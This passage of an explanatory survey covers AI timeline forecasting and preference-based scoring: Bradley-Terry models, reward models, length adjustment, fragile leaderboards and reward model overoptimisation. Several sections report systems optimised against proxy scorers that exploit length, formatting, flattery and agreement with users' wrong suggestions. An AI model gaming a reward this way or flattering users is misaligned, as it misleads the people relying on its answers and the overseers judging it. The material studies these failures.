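The group's successor model, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), has a median forecast about three to five years later than the original's. It keeps a parameter for how much easier or harder each doubling of the horizon becomes. When one reader set this parameter to 1, which makes the horizon grow exponentially with effective computing power, the forecast date for an automated coder moved to 2042. A February 2026 entry in METR's *Notes* describes a simpler model, based on the AI Futures model, that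 has eight parameters and forecasts 99% automation of AI research and development around 2032.

### Using judgement when the data cannot choose

The best argument for a model like AI 2027's is that nobody can avoid judgement here. Extending a straight line also assumes that no new cause will speed up or slow down progress. AI systems that do AI research could be such a cause, and there is little past data on their effect. Leaving that effect out sets it to zero, which may be the least plausible value. Lifland and colleagues also argue that an explicit model exposes their reasoning to criticism. Titotal's critique is good evidence for this, since it was possible only because they had published their code. Readers can also change an assumption they distrust, as *The practical value of flawed models* does by setting the accelerating curve's probability to about zero before running the simulation.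 *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* adds that titotal sometimes demanded too close a match with past data.

titotal's best reply is that a model needs either strong conceptual support or a good match with existing data before anyone bases decisions on it. With about 11 observations and many adjustable settings, the forecasters could have obtained almost any date. A simulation with thousands of runs then makes a guess look like a measurement, and readers may give it more weight than they would give the same guess stated in a sentence. One of the forecasters partly conceded this in a comment under the critique, saying that a faster exponential with verbal arguments for acceleration would have led to much the same conclusion and attracted less criticism.

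Both arguments are sound, and they support a similar practice. A forecaster can publish the date each curve gives, the probability assigned to each curve and the reason for that probability. Readers who disagree about the curve can then change the probabilities without rejecting the rest of the forecast. The original AI 2027 model did some of this for its exponential and accelerating curves, but its fixed 10% hid the uncertainty in the assumption that most needed a range.

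### Testing whether progress has sped up

An analyst can fit two straight lines that meet at a break instead of a smoothly accelerating curve. Two lines always fit past data at least as well as one, as a commenter on *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* objected, so a better fit alone is not evidence of a break. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* therefore looked at four measures. Progress sped up on three of them around the arrival of reasoning models, but a single line fit best for the fourth, WeirdML V2, a coding benchmark that allows only five attempts and no outside tools.

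Combining data from different developers can also mislead. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* observes that the leading score on the Epoch Capabilities Index began rising about twice as fast in 2024, mainly because OpenAI's scores did. Anthropic's scores sped up similarly in late 2025. Each company's rate of improvement doubled once, which could reflect the same change in training adopted at different times. An analyst who saw these as two successive accelerations of the whole field would expect a third, but a single speed-up at each company gives much less reason to expect one.

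The most dramatic break so far is in pretraining loss, a model's loss on text before any further training. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, the company reported losses for its models since GPT-3.5 on held-out code from its own codebase. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two joined lines to the figures:

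loss = a − b₁t − (b₂ − b₁) × max(0, t − τ)

The break τ fell in February 2026. The loss declined by 0.022 a year before it (b₁) and by 0.156 a year afterwards (b₂), about seven times as fast. Under standard scaling laws, the decline should slow down instead, because each doubling of computing power reduces the loss by less than the one before.

The equation has four coefficients fitted to 13 models, and the break date was chosen using the same data. To account for that choice, an analyst would simulate steady progress with realistic noise, find the best break in each simulated series, and see how often a change this large appears. A drop this steep is unlikely to be noise, but the ratio of seven depends heavily on the slow period before the drop.

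Nearly all of the improvement before the break came in roughly the first year, when the loss fell by 0.08, from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.91 for GPT-4. At 0.022 a year, the first line falls by only 0.08 or 0.09 over the whole period, so the loss changed little in the following three years or so. thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, likewise sees little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. The loss had reached about 0.76 by the time OpenAI's models began solving major mathematical problems in 2026. That is an average fall of around 0.05 a year since GPT-3.5, and the recent rate is about three times that.

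This pattern fits what gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, calls the null hypothesis to beat, which is that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. OpenAI similarly attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and in smaller part to automation, though AI systems have contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models.

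The measurement may have exaggerated the break too. thezvi notes that the figures may not correct for a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o in the tokeniser, the program that divides text into tokens. If the new tokens were 5% longer on average, the loss per token would rise by about 0.045 even if the model's ability did not change. That would hide about a third of the true improvement before 2026, but it could not produce the sharp fall afterwards. Toby Ord suspects the shape of the graph is a measurement artefact. thezvi doubts this but accepts that the held-out dataset is small.

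The break in loss does not appear in two capability indices, the Epoch Capabilities Index and MCI. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a tentative explanation from a METR research note of 5 December, which is that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. Loss cannot capture this difference or the effects of reinforcement learning. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. A sharp break in loss can therefore be real without a matching break in what finished systems can do.

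More data can help distinguish a lasting acceleration from the release of a backlog. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) includes Anthropic's loss curve, so analysts can now compare two companies. OpenAI's earlier troubles would not easily explain a break in both curves at the same time. The next few models will also help, because at the recent rate OpenAI's loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in about five months, whereas at the average rate since GPT-3.5 it would take more than a year.

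## Scoring models fitted to human preferences

A program can calculate a model's loss or check whether its code runs, but it cannot mark advice, explanations or stories as right or wrong. For these, developers show people two answers to the same prompt, ask which they prefer, and fit a model that turns many such choices into scores.

### The Bradley-Terry equation

The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

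P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(score of A − score of B)

It has the same form as the Rasch model, with a second competitor in place of the test question.

The equation follows from assuming that odds multiply. For example, if people prefer A to B at odds of 2 to 1 and B to C at 3 to 1, they prefer A to C at 6 to 1. Logarithms turn these products into sums, so each item's score is its log odds against a fixed reference item. The equation also follows from assuming that an item's appeal on any occasion is its score plus independent random noise, and that people choose whichever item appeals more. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, the result is exactly the sigmoid. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the equation as a special case of a broader probabilistic model.

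These assumptions can fail for a crowd even if they hold for each person in it. Suppose half the voters prefer A to B 90% of the time and are indifferent between B and C, while the other half are indifferent between A and B and prefer B to C 90% of the time. Each group follows the equation, so each prefers A to C 90% of the time. In the pooled votes, A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time. Given those two rates, the equation predicts that A beats C 84% of the time, but the actual rate is 90%.

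Suppose voters compare three AI systems in pairs, casting 100 votes per pair. A beats B 60 times, A beats C 70 times and B beats C 70 times. Maximum likelihood finds the scores at which each system's expected number of wins equals its actual number, which is 130 for A, 110 for B and 60 for C. With C fixed at zero, A scores 0.99 and B scores 0.71. The fitted probabilities of winning are 57% for A over B, 73% for A over C and 67% for B over C, each about three percentage points from the observed rate. On the Elo scale used in chess, where 400 points correspond to odds of ten to one, A leads B by 49 points.

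The website Chatbot Arena ranks AI systems in this way. Visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous systems and vote. When every pair of systems is compared equally often, the fitted order is the order of total wins. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) connects this to the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks candidates by how often voters prefer them to the others. A system's rank therefore depends on the other systems and the kinds of prompts in the pool, and it can change even when the system does not.

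### From ranking systems to scoring answers

A leaderboard has one coefficient per system. A reward model uses the same equation to score single answers, including answers that nobody has compared. It is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number, the reward. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers train it by maximum likelihood on pairs of chosen and rejected answers. The penalty for each pair is

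−ln sigmoid(reward of chosen answer − reward of rejected answer)

If the network gives two answers rewards of 2.0 and 0.5, it predicts that people will prefer the first answer 82% of the time. The penalty is 0.20 if a person prefers the first answer and 1.70 if they prefer the second. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that adding a constant to the rewards of all answers to one prompt changes no prediction. The comparisons therefore cannot show whether a good answer to one prompt is better than a good answer to another.

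Developers use reward models to pick the best of several answers, or to train a system by reinforcement learning to write answers that earn high rewards. Sun and Shen (2024) argue in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a reward model only has to put answers in the right order, so the exact equation is not essential. This is true when the reward model only picks the best answer, but in reinforcement learning the size of the differences between rewards also matters. Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the original system, and doubling every reward has the same effect as halving that penalty. Two reward models that agree on every ranking can therefore produce different systems, as Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution*.

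### Length, formatting and flattery

The training penalty depends only on which answer people chose, not on why they chose it. If better answers also tend to be longer, a reward model can lower its penalty by rewarding length.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya et al., 2025) looked for such patterns in 2,500 answer pairs from a public dataset used to train many leading reward models. When only one of the two answers was formatted as a list, people chose the list 65.5% of the time. With no other information, a reward model could reduce its average penalty by adding ln(0.655/0.345), or 0.64, to the reward of every list. Testing on held-out pairs from the same dataset would not reveal this shortcut, because it works on them too.

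To isolate each feature, Bharadwaj and colleagues had a language model rewrite answers to make them longer, more structured, heavier in jargon, more flattering or vaguer. It then rewrote each result to remove the added feature, so that both answers in a pair had been rewritten. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. Across the five features, the scorers disagreed with the human majority 39.4% of the time. Reward models disagreed with it more than 50% of the time on vagueness and jargon but only about 15% of the time on structure. Language models acting as judges chose the flattering version roughly 75–85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. Having more of a feature correlated at +0.36 with a reward model's preference and at −0.12 with people's.

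Some of the 39.4% disagreement is noise, since a majority of three people can easily go the other way when opinions are divided. The opposite signs of the two correlations are better evidence of a real bias. Training on extra pairs in which the exaggerated answer loses reduced the disagreement only to 32.5%.

*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) tested the cause more directly by planting flattering phrases in part of a preference dataset. An ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model trained on this dataset was generally the least accurate of the methods compared, especially when contamination was heavy.

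Attempts to remove a bias can also create the opposite bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, each with a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length and a correct answer padded to about 477 words. An older model did no better than chance when the answers were of similar length, but it usually preferred the padded correct answer to the wrong one. Several newer models, whose developers had selected training data to prevent a preference for length, more often preferred the short wrong answer when the correct one was long. Adding an expression of doubt, such as "I'm not entirely sure", to the correct answer also reduced the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%.

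To test for agreement with the user, Fein and colleagues kept only questions that a reward model answered correctly without a hint, then added a user's suggestion to the prompt.

| Reward model | Agrees with a wrong suggestion | Agrees with a right suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 99.6% |
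| DeBERTa (older) | 63% | 60% |

The AllenAI model looks almost perfect in the last column, but the middle column suggests that much of its success comes from agreeing with the user. Fein and colleagues reduced the biases about length and doubt by removing a single direction from each model's internal representation of the answer. They could not do the same for agreement, because reducing agreement with wrong suggestions also reduced useful agreement or caused other problems.

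Researchers can build a test set on which such shortcuts fail. *BiasReducer* (2026) uses 1,000 pairs of answers in which people preferred the shorter answer, even though the other was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting. A scorer that always favored the longer answer would get every pair wrong. However, selecting pairs in which people preferred the shorter answer probably also selects an unusually large number of careless votes, so even an excellent scorer should not get them all right.

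### Adjusting for length and style

An analyst can correct a judge's length bias without retraining the judge, by fitting a second model to its choices and subtracting the part due to length. An early use of this method was on AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a system's answers to 805 prompts with those of a baseline system. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) showed how easily length could change the result. The baseline, a version of GPT-4, wins 50% of comparisons with itself by definition. Its win rate rose to 64.3% when they told it to be detailed and fell to 22.9% when they told it to be concise.

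Their adjustment is a logistic regression with three terms:

log odds of a win = system term + φ × tanh(standardised difference in length) + prompt term

The tanh function levels off, so very large differences in length have little more effect than large ones. After fitting the equation, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and recalculate the win rate. Suppose that, on a typical prompt, a system's long answers add 0.8 to its log odds and the other two terms add up to −0.4. Its raw win rate is sigmoid(0.4), or 60%, and its adjusted win rate is sigmoid(−0.4), or 40%.

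After the adjustment, the GPT-4 version's win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% under the same instructions to be concise or detailed. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98. Dubois and colleagues also put a weak penalty on φ to stop developers from exploiting the adjustment. Without the penalty, a developer could cut off the answers to prompts that a system handled badly, and the regression would attribute the losses to the answers' length.

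Chatbot Arena applies the same idea to human votes. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang added four differences between the two answers to the Bradley-Terry regression: length, headers, bold text and lists. They divided the difference in length by the answers' combined length, so 20 tokens against 40 counts for much more than 500 against 520. Length had by far the largest coefficient. With style controlled for, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading systems, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues later extended the method to emojis and emotional tone.

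The main objection to adjusting for length is that longer answers are sometimes better because of what they add. The Arena team gives the example of a reasoning question, where a worked explanation makes an answer both longer and better. The regression cannot separate this effect from padding, so it attributes some of the explanation's benefit to length, and the adjustment then removes that benefit from the system's score. The team acknowledges this and says that randomised trials would help. Until such trials are done, an adjusted score is useful alongside the raw score but does not measure the quality of the content.

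The data also may not support the comparison. If a system always writes at twice the baseline's length, the data can't show how it would do at equal length. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) notes that the AlpacaEval adjustment needs both short and long answers from every system but doesn't check that it has them. The problem is more serious for AlpacaEval, which fits a separate length coefficient φ for each system, than for Chatbot Arena, which estimates a single one from everyone's votes.

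### Choosing an adjustment by its correlation

If an analyst chooses an adjustment because it raises the correlation with human rankings, the higher correlation is an in-sample result. Dubois and colleagues had only 38 systems in common with Chatbot Arena, and their bootstrap test of the rise from 0.94 to 0.98 gave a p-value of 0.07. If an analyst tried ten useless adjustments, each with an independent 7% chance of looking this good, the chance that at least one would is 52%. Dubois and colleagues justified their equation by causal reasoning and by its symmetry, which reduces this risk. The risk is greater for an analyst who tries several length formulas, style features and penalties, then keeps the combination with the highest correlation.

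Chatbot Arena's unadjusted ranking is also a flawed target because it reflects its visitors' taste for long and well-formatted answers. An adjustment that matched it perfectly would reproduce that taste. The ranking changed when the Arena team later adjusted it for style. A better test would freeze the adjustment first, then check it on systems released afterwards and against outcomes that don't depend on taste, such as factual accuracy. Checking such outcomes matters because *Style Outweighs Substance* reports that AI judges' preferences do not correlate with more concrete measures of alignment.

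### How two votes can change first place

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change a leaderboard. In a Chatbot Arena dataset of 57,477 votes, removing two votes swapped the top two systems, both versions of GPT-4. In those two votes, the runner-up had lost to systems ranked 43rd and 45th.

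Trying every possible pair of votes would take over a billion refits, so Huang and colleagues estimate each vote's influence from a single fit. For one system, with the other scores held fixed, removing a loss raises its score by approximately

p / (sum of p(1 − p) over all the system's votes)

where p is the chance of winning that the model gave it in each vote. Suppose a system has 4,000 votes and p(1 − p) averages 0.2, so the sum is 800. Removing a loss that it had a 95% chance of avoiding raises its score by 0.95/800, or about 0.2 Elo points. Removing a loss to an equal opponent raises it by about half as much. The full calculation lets all the scores change together:

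1. Fit the Bradley-Terry model to all the votes.
2. Take the closest pair of systems with one inside the top places and one outside.
3. Estimate how much removing each vote would change the gap between them.
4. Remove the votes that would shrink the gap most, up to a set limit, and refit the model exactly.
5. If the order hasn't changed, go on to the next closest pair.

Because of the exact refit, every reported change is real, though the method may miss others.

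| Data | Votes or games removed to change first place | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 17 of 109,892 | 0.02% |
| Chatbot Arena, AI judge | 9 of 49,938 | 0.02% |
| Search Arena | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, human votes | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

In the example above, removing two votes could overturn a lead of only about 0.4 Elo points, so the result mainly shows that the two GPT-4 versions were almost tied. When Huang and colleagues removed 1% of Chatbot Arena's votes at random, the leader kept its place in 77% of trials. On every other leaderboard, the leader kept its place in all trials. Chatbot Arena also publishes a ranking in which systems with overlapping intervals can share a place. Even in that ranking, removing 29 votes, only 0.05% of the total, was enough to change the group in first place.

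Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench rankings are more robust because experts judged answers to carefully designed questions. MT-bench also compares only six systems, which may be further apart in quality. The basketball result supports this second explanation, since the outcomes of games don't depend on voters' judgment. A first place that depends on so few votes is weak evidence that a system is the best, but the method gives no reason to doubt large gaps between systems.

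### When a system is optimised against the scorer

The biases and close calls described so far are present as soon as the analyst fits the scorer. Other errors appear only when a developer trains a system to score higher or selects its highest-scoring answers.

Random error in the scorer cannot explain all of the damage. Suppose a reward is the true quality plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves with the same variance. Answers whose reward is two units above average are then, on average, one unit above average in quality. The reward exaggerates the improvement, but average quality never falls, however hard the developer selects. If it does fall, there is another cause, such as a scorer that learned from ordinary answers that longer is better and so gives high scores to absurdly long ones.

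Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured such falls in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model, the "gold" model, instead. They trained smaller proxy models on its choices, optimised against the proxies and recorded the gold reward. The KL divergence measures how far a system's answers have moved from those of the original system, and they used its square root, d, to measure the amount of optimisation. If the system generates n answers and returns the one with the highest proxy score, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n.

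They fitted two equations for the gold reward:

- best of n: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

With made-up coefficients of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best-of-n curve gives a gold reward of 0.90 at n = 10. It peaks at 1.25 near n = 1,400 and drops to 1.16 at n = 60,000, while the proxy reward keeps rising. In the experiments, larger proxies had a smaller β, so their gold reward fell more slowly.

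Gao and colleagues chose both equations by trial and error. They settled on the best-of-n equation using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, although d increased by only 30% over that range. The reinforcement learning equation cannot hold at the start of training, where its slope is infinite. The experiments leave out any difference between what people choose and what they want, because the gold model's choices were correct by definition.

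*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found similar curves for methods that train a system on preferences without a separate reward model. The reinforcement learning equation fitted these methods' win rates well, but a quadratic in d, the same form as the best-of-n equation, had a similar error, so the results did not settle which equation is correct.

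*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives a limit on the attainable gain that also depends on the amount of preference data. It assumes that the quality of possible answers follows a bell curve, so the best of n answers is at most about √(2 ln n) standard deviations above average. Since M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, the data cannot support a larger gain than picking the best of those. The attainable gain therefore grows roughly as the square root of ln M or of the KL divergence, whichever is smaller.

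Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, varying M from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, √(ln M) fitted the peak gold reward with an R-squared of 0.992, compared with 0.990 for ln M, 0.803 for √M and 0.571 for M. This rules out √M and M but doesn't separate √(ln M) from ln M for this proxy, and ln M fitted slightly better when the labels were noisy. For the larger proxies with clean labels, the tests favoured √(ln M). If the number of comparisons were a thousand times that in the largest dataset, the gold reward would rise from its level at the largest dataset by 85% of the increase seen across the whole experiment under √(ln M), and by 111% under ln M. The law describes the best attainable reward, not how fast the reward falls after the peak.

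### Corrections that move the problem

Correcting the scorer for length does not necessarily prevent overoptimisation. The 2024 study of direct methods found that a length correction did not reduce it and might have made it worse. The experiment by Lamparth and colleagues suggests one reason. They trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters to maximise a reward model's score minus a penalty for each token. With the strongest penalty, the average answer shortened from 204 to 170 tokens, but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty caused both changes. The size of the effect may differ in larger models, since the experiment used only this one.

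Lamparth and colleagues use the term bias substitution for a correction that moves a bias elsewhere instead of removing it. For example, reward models tend to penalise hedging, and hedging takes words, so a system under pressure to be brief can score higher by leaving it out. They also proved that no score calculated on a fixed set of answers can always distinguish a successful correction from bias substitution, even if the analyst knows the true quality of every answer in the set. The difference appears only in the answers the system writes after optimisation.

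Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published corrections and found that none came with enough evidence to rule out substitution. One method reduced the average correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04 when answers to different prompts were pooled. But selection takes place among answers to the same prompt, and there the four strongest reward models favoured shorter answers after the correction, three of them by more than their original bias. Lamparth and colleagues recommend optimising at least two different systems against the corrected scorer, then reporting changes in length, confidence and flattery as well as accuracy.
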